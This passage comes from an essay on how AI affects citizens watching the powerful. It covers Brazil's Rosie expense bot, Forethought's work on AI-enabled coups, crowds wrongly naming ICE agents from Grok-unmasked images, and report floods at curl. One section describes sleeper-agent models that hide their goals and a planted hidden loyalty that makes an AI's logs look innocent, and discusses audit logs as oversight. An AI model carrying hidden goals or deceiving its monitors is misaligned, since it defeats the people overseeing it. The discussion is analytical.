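For example, the rules forbid claims for alcohol and other people's meals, so Rosie looked for receipts that listed beer, wine or more than one full meal. It also checked for suppliers that had closed down and for purchases that would have required a member to be in two places at once. This method can catch only the tricks its designers think of, and it needs clear rules. According to *Bots against corruption*, Rosie did not cover the Senate because the Senate's spending rules were vaguer.

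According to *Empowering political participation through artificial intelligence*, Rosie flagged more than 8,000 claims in about six months, and the team reported 629 of them, involving 216 of the 513 members. Odilla and Veloso give different figures. They say volunteers spent five days in January 2017 checking the flagged claims one by one, then sent the house 587 requests about 971 of them and received 62 answers. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 8,000 flags were mistaken.

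The requests had overwhelmed the small office that handled expenses, which began sending standard replies telling the volunteers to ask the politicians themselves. The volunteers then tried the federal audit court and the prosecution service, but these bodies would not normally open a case unless the loss was above 10,000 or 76,000 reais, depending on the procedure. According to the second part of the World Bank post, taking a politician to court costs more than $15,000, so an official had little reason to pursue a padded lunch bill. In Becker's formula, Rosie had greatly raised the chance of detection, but the chance of a sanction stayed close to zero.

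One of the founders responded by giving Rosie a Twitter account. The account named the politician behind each suspicious claim and linked to the record, which broke the project's rule against naming anyone before the authorities had answered. The founders recall that politicians reacted at once and some paid money back, but no total seems to exist. The only repayment for which Odilla and Veloso give a figure was 727 reais, roughly $200, which a member had claimed for 13 meals in a single day. The press reported it in 2016, before Rosie was on Twitter.

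The project's leaders also wrote that members' spending on meals had fallen by about 10% since Rosie was introduced. They had no comparison group, and Brazil was in a deep recession when the project began, so members may have had other reasons to spend less.

### Why Rosie faded

Rosie's posts never drew many replies or shares, though the account had about 40,000 followers. Twitter's rules on automated accounts then stopped the program from tagging politicians, and reactions fell further. Open Knowledge Brasil, a civic technology group, took over the project in 2018, and the founders left. By July 2021, 155 regular donors covered only 62% of a monthly budget of about $870.

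Rosie stopped posting on 10 November 2022. One follower suspected Twitter's new charges for automated accounts, but nobody confirmed the cause. A volunteer had fixed a similar stoppage, caused by a memory fault, in 2021, but this time the account was still silent almost a year later. Odilla, in *From concerned citizens to civic bots*, notes that anti-corruption tools often attract attention at launch and then go dormant.

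Some of the project's effects outlasted its posts. The founders began by extracting text from pictures of receipts. *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (Kerley, Miller and Campagnucci, 2024) describes how public pressure later led Congress to publish its expense data in machine-readable form. People across Brazil wanted to use Rosie's code on their own city councils, but hardly any councils published comparable data.

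An older Brazilian project, Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), relied more on people and seems to have recovered more money. It also uses software to find suspicious claims, but volunteers examine the receipts. In its first operation, they visited and photographed the addresses of politicians' suppliers to check whether the companies were real. OPS calculates that politicians have repaid 6.22 million reais, about $1.2 million, because of its work. Some of its findings led to convictions, and one politician went to prison.

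That total is the group's own figure. OPS also started three years earlier and investigates state and city governments as well. It had more success with the authorities, too. An official at the federal audit court advised its founder to report many cases together, because the court tended to shelve single complaints. OPS then reported 20 members of Congress at once, and the official introduced the founder to a journalist, who got the story onto national television. A program that added up each politician's small claims before reporting them might have helped Rosie's volunteers in the same way.

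### Reading what no one has time to read

Rosie needed information in tables, but most public records are ordinary prose. Brazilian cities announce contracts, laws and appointments in official gazettes, where the same company might appear under its full name, its trademark or its tax number. Open Knowledge Brasil turned to these gazettes in 2021 with Querido Diário ("Dear Diary"). By 2024 the project had collected gazettes from more than 410 cities, home to 30% of the population. With a language model, a resident could ask which company the city hired to clean a river and whether earlier contracts had run over budget.

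In 2024, Kerley and colleagues still considered general chatbots unsuitable where accuracy was essential, because the chatbots often made things up. Models also performed worse in Portuguese than in English. Groups could train a model for their specific task, but lawyers and other specialists then had to check its answers, and their time could cost more than the technology.

Alice, a Brazilian government program that looks for irregularities in public tenders, was 88% accurate in testing but only 74% accurate in later audits. These figures are older than today's language models, which may do much better, but the drop is still a reason to distrust an accuracy rate that comes only from a developer's own tests.

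Some errors are also much easier to catch than others. When AI suggests which street a photograph shows, an investigator can check the suggestion against satellite or street-level images, and a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes. But an innocent person may suffer if AI matches a face to the wrong name.

In a large leak, the software's worst errors may be the relevant documents it misses. Journalists can't detect these errors by checking only the files the program selected, but they can estimate the number missed by reading a random sample of the files it rejected. Suppose a program searches a million files and marks nearly all of them as irrelevant. If journalists read 500 of the rejected files at random and find five that matter, the program has probably missed about 10,000, although the true number could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 23,000.

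AI also can't find what nobody recorded. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) uses the reports of Brazil's municipal audits. Those reports are informative because auditors spent days in each municipality asking questions and taking photographs.

### Doing without staff

AI could free leaders from their dependence on other people, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. This independence may be more valuable than faster reading to the people whom citizens watch.

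Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. With obedient AI systems doing those jobs, a dictator would no longer have to win anyone's support. Similarly, a chief executive who had replaced an AI company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the company's next model, and no engineer would be there to report it.

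Some recent history supports the first part of the argument. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several military commanders refused orders during South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse.

Suppose everyone who knows about an abuse has a 2% chance of refusing to take part or leaking it, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one does so is 87% with 100 people, 18% with ten and 6% with three. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that each person becomes more likely to speak up when fewer others could do it instead. But a leader who needs only three people can pick the three most loyal, and will know whom to suspect if the secret gets out.

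Davidson and colleagues wrote about AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and they assumed that governments and armies would use it. They expected public pressure to make such systems follow the law, but they worried about cases where the designers had left the priorities unclear, such as a military robot trained to obey both the law and the head of state without guidance on what to do when the two conflict.

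Leaders could do without human help sooner for some kinds of abuse than for others. Clerical work is the easiest to automate, such as searching critics' messages and tax records for an excuse to prosecute them. A government would still need prosecutors and judges to convict anyone.

Physical force still requires people, such as the immigration agents in Minneapolis. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to under $1. They acknowledge that robots would have to improve significantly to match people at every task.

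Leaders also depend on people they don't employ. xAI needed suppliers for its turbines and regulators who would not intervene, and replacing its own staff with AI would not have changed that. Forethought suggests that a head of state might pressure judges to permit automation, but pressuring a judge is harder than dismissing a clerk.

The order in which these jobs disappear disadvantages citizens with cameras. The abuses that AI makes easiest to commit with few people happen mostly on computers, where passers-by can't film them and insiders were often the only witnesses.

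Hadshar thinks outside checks could also weaken without formally disappearing. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she imagined a United States that still holds elections, but whose political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Voters would have less influence because the economy no longer depended on their work.

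One objection is that almost everyone would lose from such a change and so has a reason to resist it. Hadshar replied that people might not manage to coordinate in time. She also said that AI could make coordination much easier, in which case the majority might become more powerful than ever.

### Would machines leave better records?

Replacing officials with AI may also leave fewer human witnesses but better evidence. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and automatically create records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. An official may forget or lie about what a minister said, but a complete log of an AI agent's work would contain every instruction it received and every file it opened.

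The log helps outsiders only if someone independent can read it. Forethought notes that government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data, so the agency may hold the only copy and can delete it or restrict access to it, much as police departments control body-camera footage. Someone with access also has to go looking for wrongdoing in the log, whereas a clerk who sees something wrong can decide to call a journalist.

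A log could also be misleading, because if somebody has given a system a secret loyalty, its written reasoning might still look innocent. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them.

Forethought therefore wants the US government to log its use of AI comprehensively and to treat the logs as federal records. Software would report suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have more capacity to examine AI in national security. Developers could also train government AI systems to follow the law rather than just obey instructions, so that the systems would refuse some of the unlawful orders that staff refuse now. It isn't yet clear which laws such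 a system should follow, or how it should judge whether an action is likely to break one.

Measures like these can shift power as well as limit it. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly adding a way to switch off systems that a government was misusing. Most of the proposals also give the evidence to Congress or a court, so they would do more for central oversight than for ordinary citizens.

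### Who gets the strongest models

Citizens often can't use the same AI as the people they watch. Developers limit access to some of their strongest models, and others cost too much to run on millions of documents. According to Forethought, an executive order gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

The main alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The best ones are some months behind the strongest models, but they let investigators keep leaked files on their own computers instead of sending them to an AI company that might be the subject of the leak.

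A lack of money may hold civic groups back more than the delay does. Rosie's supporters couldn't raise $870 a month, and private companies can easily outbid a charity for AI specialists. Kerley and colleagues add that cloud services usually charge in US dollars, so a Brazilian group's costs rise whenever its currency falls.

A delay of a few months rarely ruins an audit. An expense claim from 2016 is still public, and citizens can check it again with a better model in 2027. Delay could matter much more in a cyberattack or an attempt to seize power, where the side with the stronger model may need to succeed only once.

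Many watching tasks don't need the strongest model. Rosie used fairly simple statistics, and one group that Kerley and colleagues consulted found corruption in public purchasing by analysing networks of connections. The judgements in the last column of this table are rough.

| Watching task | What it mainly requires | Does it need the strongest model? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking expenses against clear rules | Data in tables and simple statistics | No |
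| Finding suspicious links between companies that bid for public contracts | Ownership records and network analysis | No |
| Searching gazettes, permits or leaked files | A model that reads the language well, and people to check its answers | Usually not |
| Comparing a company's conduct with its safety framework | Close reading and expert judgement | It may help |
| Detecting that an advanced AI system is hiding something | Access to the system and its logs, and the ability to follow its work | Probably |

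Even for the last task, a stronger model can't make up for a lack of access, as Goyal and colleagues found in their test with swapped answers.

AI therefore probably favours the watchers where wrongdoing leaves a public record and someone is willing to act on it, and the watched where their work happens out of sight and used to need many people.

### Proposals for civil society

Forethought suggests several ways to narrow the gap. The first is an organisation that tells the public how the government uses AI. It would run an automatic tracker of executive orders, agency directives, emergency declarations, relevant purchases and decisions to reclassify documents, and publish the most important developments. Most of this is routine reading, which current AI does cheaply. Rosie's history suggests the harder part would be paying someone to maintain the tracker after the first year.

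The organisation would also file systematic requests under the Freedom of Information Act for purchasing records, decisions about how agencies use AI, and usage logs. Serenata de Amor tried something similar on a small scale and got 62 answers to 587 requests. AI makes it easy to write thousands of requests but doesn't give an agency more staff to answer them. Fewer, well-chosen requests might work better, with money set aside to sue when an agency refuses.

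Another proposal is a coalition of AI researchers who would refuse to work on certain uses of AI. Each would pledge individually, which Forethought thinks would avoid problems with competition law. The model is the Federation of American Scientists, which people who had worked on the atomic bomb founded in 1945. It supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control, and its public estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals became a standard reference.

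This proposal is the only one of the three with a built-in sanction, because AI companies pay these researchers very high salaries and would find it hard to replace them. But the researchers' leverage, like a soldier's or a clerk's, will shrink as AI takes over more of their work, so a coalition would have the most influence if it formed soon.

Forethought also recommends tools that help people verify where information came from and communicate privately. It expects these tools to help if checks on power erode slowly, but not if someone takes over suddenly with advanced military technology. Private communication can also protect people who are plotting together.

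The proposals' author thinks civil society could easily start on them, but worries more about "how much of a difference it will ultimately make". The doubt is greatest for classified work, where the author fears monitoring may matter most. Agencies can refuse to release properly classified records, and a tracker could at best show that a document had become secret, not what it contained. For military and intelligence uses of AI, the public would still depend largely on insiders, whose legal protection is limited and whose jobs AI may replace.

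## When do crowds accuse the wrong people?

AI tools can help citizens accuse the wrong person as quickly as the right one. After a masked immigration agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, X users uploaded stills from the bystander videos and asked Grok to remove his mask. Grok generated pictures of a bare-faced man in the same uniform. Duke's *Fact Check* noted that one user's caption said Grok had made the image. Other users passed it off as a photograph. One post drew more than a million views, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good*.

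NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reported that by late that evening the face was circulating with a name, Steve Grove. Nobody has established where the name came from. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reported that the disinformation expert Renée DiResta thought users had probably put the invented face through a reverse image search.

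False claims about an ICE agent's identity harmed at least two men. According to *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Missouri, looked like the man in the picture but had never been to Minnesota. Strangers threatened him and his family, and Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. The other man, Steve Grove, is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. People online proposed finding his address, called for a boycott and accused his newspaper of a cover-up, although it was the first to name the real agent, Jonathan Ross.

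Some of the accusers wanted a proper legal process. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) quoted a Facebook post that gave the county prosecutor's phone number and urged readers to demand that she prosecute Grove. The prosecutor had the authority to act on the complaint, but Grove was innocent.

### What software can't see

An image generator fills in a hidden jaw by drawing one that plausibly fits the visible eyes and forehead. Many jaws would fit, and the photograph contains little information about which is right. The software produces realistic pictures, so the result looks like a photograph even if the details are wrong.

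Cooper and Farid (2026) tested the accuracy of such guesses in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*. They removed the lower half of 400 faces, asked commercial AI tools to restore them, and used face-recognition software to compare the results with the originals. On the software's scale, two photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people scored 0.04. Restored faces scored 0.52 with Gemini, 0.51 with Grok (tested on only 80 faces) and 0.34 with ChatGPT. The guesses were therefore much better than random, but they matched the originals less well than a second real photograph would, even though each restored face had the same pose and lighting as its original, which made matching easier.

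A more realistic test used news photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, then compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The average score was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.37 for Gemini. When ChatGPT unmasked one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. The models might reconstruct an unknown agent's face less accurately, since they may have seen the senators' faces in training.

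Newer models' reconstructions may be more accurate, but they will still be guesses. Some specialised programs do preserve a person's likeness when much of the face is missing. The program described in *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this by using other photographs of the same person, five in the paper's tests. This does not help identify a stranger, since anyone who has those photographs already knows whose they are. It could also be dangerous if a crowd already had a suspect, because a program given five pictures of Steve Grove would presumably draw his face under the mask.

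### Ten innocent matches

Even a clear photograph of a real face can lead to the wrong person if the search covers enough people. Suppose a face search covers 10 million people and has a false match rate of one in a million, meaning that any given innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. On average, it will return

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 innocent people

At most one match is correct. If the search finds it, the list has about 11 names, so each has about a one in eleven chance of being right. The false match rate is the chance that an innocent person matches. It sounds reassuring because people easily mistake it for the chance that a matched person is innocent.

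A match is less likely to be right when AI has reconstructed the part of the face hidden by a mask. Cooper and Farid found that 52.3% of the senators unmasked this way failed to match their own portraits when the software was set to a false match rate of one in a million. If the agent's reconstructed face were as likely to fail, a match would be right only about one time in 22. If the search didn't include a photograph of him, every match would be wrong.

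A second piece of evidence can greatly improve the odds. Suppose it is certain to fit the guilty person and also fits a share r of innocent people. On average, 10 × r innocent matches remain, so a person who fits both pieces of evidence is guilty with a probability of about 1/(1 + 10r).

| Share of innocent people the second piece of evidence fits | Innocent matches left, on average | Chance that a match is right |
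|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

A second piece of evidence helps only if it is independent of the first. Steven Grove's resemblance to the picture added no evidence if a face search had picked him because of that resemblance. A thousand posts naming him count for no more than one if the people posting copied each other. A sceptic who repeated the search with the same image would probably get the same names and might take that as confirmation. A new image from Grok would be only slightly better, because it would be based on the same eyes.

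Independent evidence suggested that Grove was the wrong person. He lived in another state, and he told a local newspaper that he had 20 inches of hair. Anyone could have confirmed both by calling his shop.

### The student and the grey Nissan

A month earlier, strangers online had tried to solve another crime, with one very bad result and one very good one. On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. Police released images of a suspect whose face was partly hidden.

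Two days later, an X account posted one of those images beside a photograph of Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian student at Brown. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) reports that users claimed Kharbouch's "gait" matched the gunman's, then noticed that university web pages mentioning him had disappeared. An account with nearly four million followers asked why the pages were gone. According to Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025), a prominent venture capitalist called Kharbouch "very likely" the shooter, and a senior Justice Department official spread the suspicions about the missing pages.

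Kharbouch's lawyers said the pages were taken down as a precaution because people were already attacking him. If so, the accusations had led to the very removal that was taken as evidence for them. He received death threats, and his lawyers had to answer questions from the authorities about where he had been that day. Rhode Island's Attorney General, Peter Neronha, said publicly on 16 December that police would be looking for the student if his name were relevant to the investigation, but the accusations continued. When police identified someone else, whoever ran the account that had first posted the photographs denied having accused Kharbouch and wished him "good luck in your life".

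Meanwhile, a man known publicly only as John wrote on Reddit that police should look for a grey Nissan with Florida plates, "possibly a rental". He had seen the suspect unlock it and then back away. According to the Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026), someone else sent the post to the tip line on 16 December. No video released by then had shown such a car, so John could hardly have got the detail from the news. Investigators rechecked their own footage and found a Nissan.

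John spoke to detectives the next day. The police could now search the city's number-plate cameras, which had recorded the car at least 14 times, according to *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* (O'Brien, 2025). They found the name Claudio Neves Valente in a rental company's records, and the company's security video showed him in the same clothes as the gunman. Officers found him dead on 18 December, and his DNA matched traces from the scene.

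John reported something he had seen himself, whereas Kharbouch's accusers were interpreting pictures that police already had. His tip was also specific enough to be proved wrong. Perhaps most importantly, he pointed to a car and left the police to find the driver. If the Nissan had belonged to a tourist, detectives would have lost a few hours and the tourist might have had to answer some awkward questions. That mistake would have been easier to correct than a false name sent to millions of people.

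The forum may have helped too. Gizmodo's *How a Reddit Post Helped Find the Brown University Shooting Suspect* noted that other users urged John to contact the authorities. The forum's chief moderator told O'Brien that the group was wary of witch hunts. He remembered that in 2013 Reddit users wrongly linked a missing Brown student to the Boston Marathon bombing because of a supposed resemblance to a grainy image.

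Some of John's conduct would have been unfair to an innocent man. Before the shooting, he followed Neves Valente, the gunman, around the neighbourhood in what John called a "game of cat and mouse", until Neves Valente asked why John was harassing him (quoted in Kruesi (2025), *‘He blew this case right open’*).

### Who gets exposed

Doxxing means publishing someone's personal details, such as a home address, without their consent. It seldom seems to be aimed at the powerful. In *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame*, Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues (2017) collected doxxing files from text-sharing sites and message boards and examined several hundred closely. Most victims were male, their average age was in the early twenties, and very few were celebrities. About nine in ten files gave an address. People who explained why they had posted a file usually cited justice or revenge. After being doxxed,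 victims became more likely to close their social media accounts or make them private. Many of these sites were used by gamers and hackers, so the findings may not apply well to campaigns against officials.

*Digital Vigilantism as Weaponisation of Visibility* (Trottier, 2017) describes people who take offence at what other citizens have done and retaliate together online. The punishment is often unwanted attention, which nobody can limit to fit the offence. The paper is mainly about citizens punishing each other, and no one seems to have measured how often the targets hold any power.

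Some campaigns do target officials. *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* (Ng) describes the ICE List, run from the Netherlands by the activist Dominick Skinner, which had by then published the names of more than 100 ICE employees. Skinner estimated that at least 20 were officers who had worn masks during arrests. His group used AI to generate a likely face from video, and volunteers then ran it through PimEyes, a public face-search service. The list also included back-office staff, who presumably have little say in how agents use force.

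Skinner acknowledged that about 60% of the results were wrong, and said volunteers checked them by another method before publishing a name. How many innocent people are named depends on how well that check works. Out of 100 initial results, about 40 would be right and 60 wrong. If the check kept all 40 correct names and let through one in 20 of the wrong ones, three of the 43 published names would belong to innocent people. If it let through one in four of the wrong names, 15 of 55 would. ICE did not comment on the list's accuracy.

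Skinner said he published no addresses or contact details, but he accepted that a name was enough to find them. An ICE spokesperson said such lists put officers' lives at risk. Anyone listed by mistake faces the same danger and may not know why strangers are angry.

### Checking before naming

The Berkeley Protocol, the United Nations manual for open-source investigators, tells them to examine an item's source, file and content. The picture of the unmasked agent would have failed these checks quickly. Duke looked for other footage from the scene and found video of the same man in the same spot, making the same gesture, with his mask on.

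Finding the right name took longer. Sawyer, Mannix and Nelson, in *Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis*, combined several kinds of evidence:

- Hours after the shooting, Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said that a vehicle had dragged the agent in an earlier incident.
- Court records described a driver dragging an ICE officer in a Minneapolis suburb in June 2025. The indictment didn't name the officer, but exhibits and a witness list identified him as Jonathan Ross.
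- DHS confirmed that the same officer was involved in both incidents.
- A law enforcement source confirmed that Ross was the shooter.

None of this depended on recognising his face. The Intercept's *ICE Agent Who Shot Renee Nicole Good Identified as Jonathan Ross* (2026) used a photograph only to test a name that reporters already had. They compared images from the scene with one on the Facebook page of a man listed in public records as Ross's father. They also checked property records, phoned the father and went to an address listed for Ross. A resemblance is much stronger evidence when investigators check one suspect than when software searches millions of strangers, because a search that large is far more likely to find someone who looks similar by coincidence.

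Careful reporters still make mistakes. The Intercept later corrected its story because it had attributed another agent's shouted order to Ross.

The Star Tribune published Ross's name within about 30 hours of the shooting, but the false name had been spreading since the previous evening. Amateurs could have taken many of the same steps as the newspaper, since Noem's remark and the court records were public. AI would probably have been more useful for searching those records than for drawing a face.

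Official secrecy added to the delay. Minnesota usually publishes the names of state and local officers involved in shootings, but DHS would not confirm Ross's name and told the Star Tribune to delete its story. If agents had to identify themselves, citizens would have less reason to guess who they are. Senator Gary Peters has co-sponsored a bill that would require this of ICE officials, though an aide told Ng that Peters also had "serious concerns" about outside groups using facial recognition to identify them.

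## When do reports swamp those who must check them?

The Star Tribune's reporters needed about 30 hours to confirm the name of one immigration agent. A regulator that receives thousands of reports a year can't spend that long on each, and most turn out to be wrong, trivial or impossible to prove.

### The cost of a valid report

Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, 5% of them are valid, and each takes two hours to check. The staff spend 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, to find 50 valid reports, or 40 hours for each one. In general, the time needed to find a valid report is the time it takes to check one report divided by the share that are valid.

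If AI makes reports so easy to write that 10,000 arrive, and only 80 are valid, the checking time rises to 250 hours. But AI might also make reports better, so the last row of the table assumes that 15% of the 10,000 are valid.

| Situation | Reports | Valid | Hours to check them all | Hours per valid report | Valid reports found in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 40 | 50 |
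| Many poor reports | 10,000 | 80 | 20,000 | 250 | 8 |
| Many good reports | 10,000 | 1,500 | 20,000 | 13 | 150 |

The last column matters most for an office that can't hire anyone. With many poor reports, one employee who picks reports at random finds 8 valid ones instead of 50, although the public has sent in 30 more valid ones than before. In the deterrence formula, detection has improved a little, but the chance of verification has fallen by 90%.

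Good reports can also swamp an office. In the last row each valid report is cheap to find, but 1,350 of them go unread.

### How curl's reports got better and more numerous

Both kinds of flood have hit curl, a free program that phones, cars, televisions and servers use to transfer data over the internet. Its small team of maintainers has no power over anyone, but curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed figures on security reports from strangers.

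For years the curl project paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. About 15% to 16% of the reports it received in 2024 described one, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted chatbot output about flaws that didn't exist. In one week that December, the project received twelve reports through HackerOne, a platform for such reports, and confirmed none of them (Stenberg, 2025, in his newsletter *Daniel's week*). The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. It also left HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) called leaving a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and the project returned in March, still without rewards.

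Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports that arrived from March onwards were much better. Nearly all involved AI, but the share that described real vulnerabilities was back at the 2024 level or higher.

| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Baseline | 15–16% |
| 2025 | More than twice the baseline | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | Four to five times the baseline by May | 15–16% or higher |

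Better AI tools are probably the main reason the reports to curl improved. When someone asked Stenberg what the project had done to improve them, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", and people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Curl had just stopped paying for reports, though, which may have discouraged careless ones.

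The improvement did not reduce the maintainers' work. By late May they were receiving more than one report a day. For each real flaw, someone had to judge how serious it was, write a fix, work out which versions it affected and publish a detailed warning. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. In April he thought the project might publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. He later reported that it had confirmed 81 by November.

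Many of the new reports correctly identify bugs but exaggerate how serious they are. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The fix suggested in one of the rejected reports would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about. A regulator might face a similar problem if people used AI to report every late form as fraud.

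People who dislike AI have told Stenberg to ignore these reports. He refuses because the flaws are real whoever finds them, and attackers can use the same tools. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. In rare conditions, it would have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and released a fix a month later.

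Reports about powerful people may not improve as quickly as security reports, because nobody can run a program to find out whether a minister took a bribe. A good security report includes a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, so maintainers can confirm the flaw by running it. Stenberg says that writing one used to be difficult but now takes "a prompt or two".

### Tips, complaints and requests to public bodies

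Public bodies are also receiving more reports, but there is much less evidence about the quality of those reports. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips, roughly 8% more than the year before. About 12,000 of them came from two people who had also sent more than half of the previous year's tips. Tips from everyone else rose by roughly a third, from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000. A broader count of tips, complaints and referrals reached a record 53,753, nearly 19% more than in the previous year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

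The SEC has fewer people to read tips. It has lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. It filed 583 enforcement actions in the 2024 financial year, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, as WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) shows. The agency's new leaders also changed its priorities and say they don't measure success by the number of cases, so the decline doesn't necessarily show that tips have overwhelmed the agency.

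The SEC's annual report doesn't mention AI or give the share of tips that are valid. The agency rewarded 48 whistleblowers in 2025, according to the report, and 65 in 2026, according to WilmerHale. It makes these awards after a case has ended, often years after the tip, so the number of awards reveals little about the quality of tips arriving now.

Complaints about banks and lenders provide better evidence on AI. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) looked for statistical traces of AI in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US regulator, and estimated that AI had helped to write about 18% of the text by late 2024. The bureau received about 3.2 million complaints that year, nearly twice as many as in 2023. Most of that growth must have had other causes, because even if none of the AI-assisted complaints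 would otherwise have existed, 18% of 3.2 million is less than 600,000, while the increase was about 1.5 million.

The same caution applies to freedom-of-information requests. US federal agencies received about 1.5 million in the 2024 fiscal year, a quarter more than the year before, and their backlog grew by about a third to roughly 267,000. Most requests went to the Department of Homeland Security, which holds immigration files. People seeking their own records probably account for much more of the increase than campaigners using chatbots.

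### Sharing the checking

An overloaded office can ask the public to help check reports. The curl software project first stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. The maintainers rested and no emergency followed, but the reports resumed in August. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to post less serious vulnerabilities on a public page, where anyone can comment or propose a fix. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were less serious than those curl still handles in private.

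Publishing unchecked reports lets attackers read them too. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor software flaws, but publishing unchecked accusations against named people would be much harder to accept.

Community Notes, a feature of X, shares the checking among volunteers but withholds the result until enough of them agree. A contributor writes a short correction to a misleading post, and other contributors rate it. If X simply published the notes with the most votes, a large group of like-minded users could attach a note to any post they disliked. X therefore looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. The core of the method has four steps:

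1. The software turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful.
2. It finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings with the formula: predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n. Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n is to people in general. The viewpoint of the rater is f_u and the slant of the note is f_n, so their product is positive when both lean the same way.
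3. It penalises large values of i_n more heavily than large values of f_n. If a shared viewpoint can explain why people like a note, the note gets little credit for being helpful in general.
4. X shows the note to everyone if enough people have rated it and i_n reaches about 0.4.

Nobody tells the software which raters are on the left or right. It infers their viewpoints from who agrees with whom.

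Suppose 100 equally generous people rate two notes, and 80 of them have a viewpoint of 1 while 20 have a viewpoint of −1. All 80 of the larger group find the first note helpful, and none of the smaller group do. The second note appeals to 70% of each group. The first note has more supporters, 80 against 70. But its average rating is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, and the midpoint is 0.5. If μ is 0.2, the first note's i_n is 0.3, which is too low. The second note's is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so X would publish it. (This leaves out the penalties in step 3.)

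Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received a note with similar posts that didn't. They estimated that a note reduced reposts after its publication by about 46%, but reposts over the post's whole life by only a little over 11%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposting happened before the typical note appeared.

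Most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10% of them. The notes published in 2025 took an average of 14 days to appear, down from more than 100 in 2022. Many of the unpublished notes were presumably poor. But CCDH, the group that counted Grok's images, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which someone had written an accurate note. On 209 of them (74%), X had not shown the note to all users.

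This method is therefore weakest where citizens most want to restrain the powerful. A true note about a popular politician needs approval from people who usually agree with that politician's supporters. An insider's claim would be even less likely to win approval, since the raters cannot check what happened inside a company.

### Fees, reputations and AI triage

**Fees.** An office could charge a deposit for each report and refund it if the report is valid. With a $50 deposit, someone who sends 1,000 machine-written reports, eight of them valid, would lose $49,600, while a careful witness with an even chance of being right would lose $25 on average. Ending curl's rewards also made careless reports less profitable. But a deposit makes honest reporting more expensive too, which in the volunteer's dilemma would leave more abuses unreported. It would shut out people who can't spare $50, and insiders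 who can't pay without revealing who they are.

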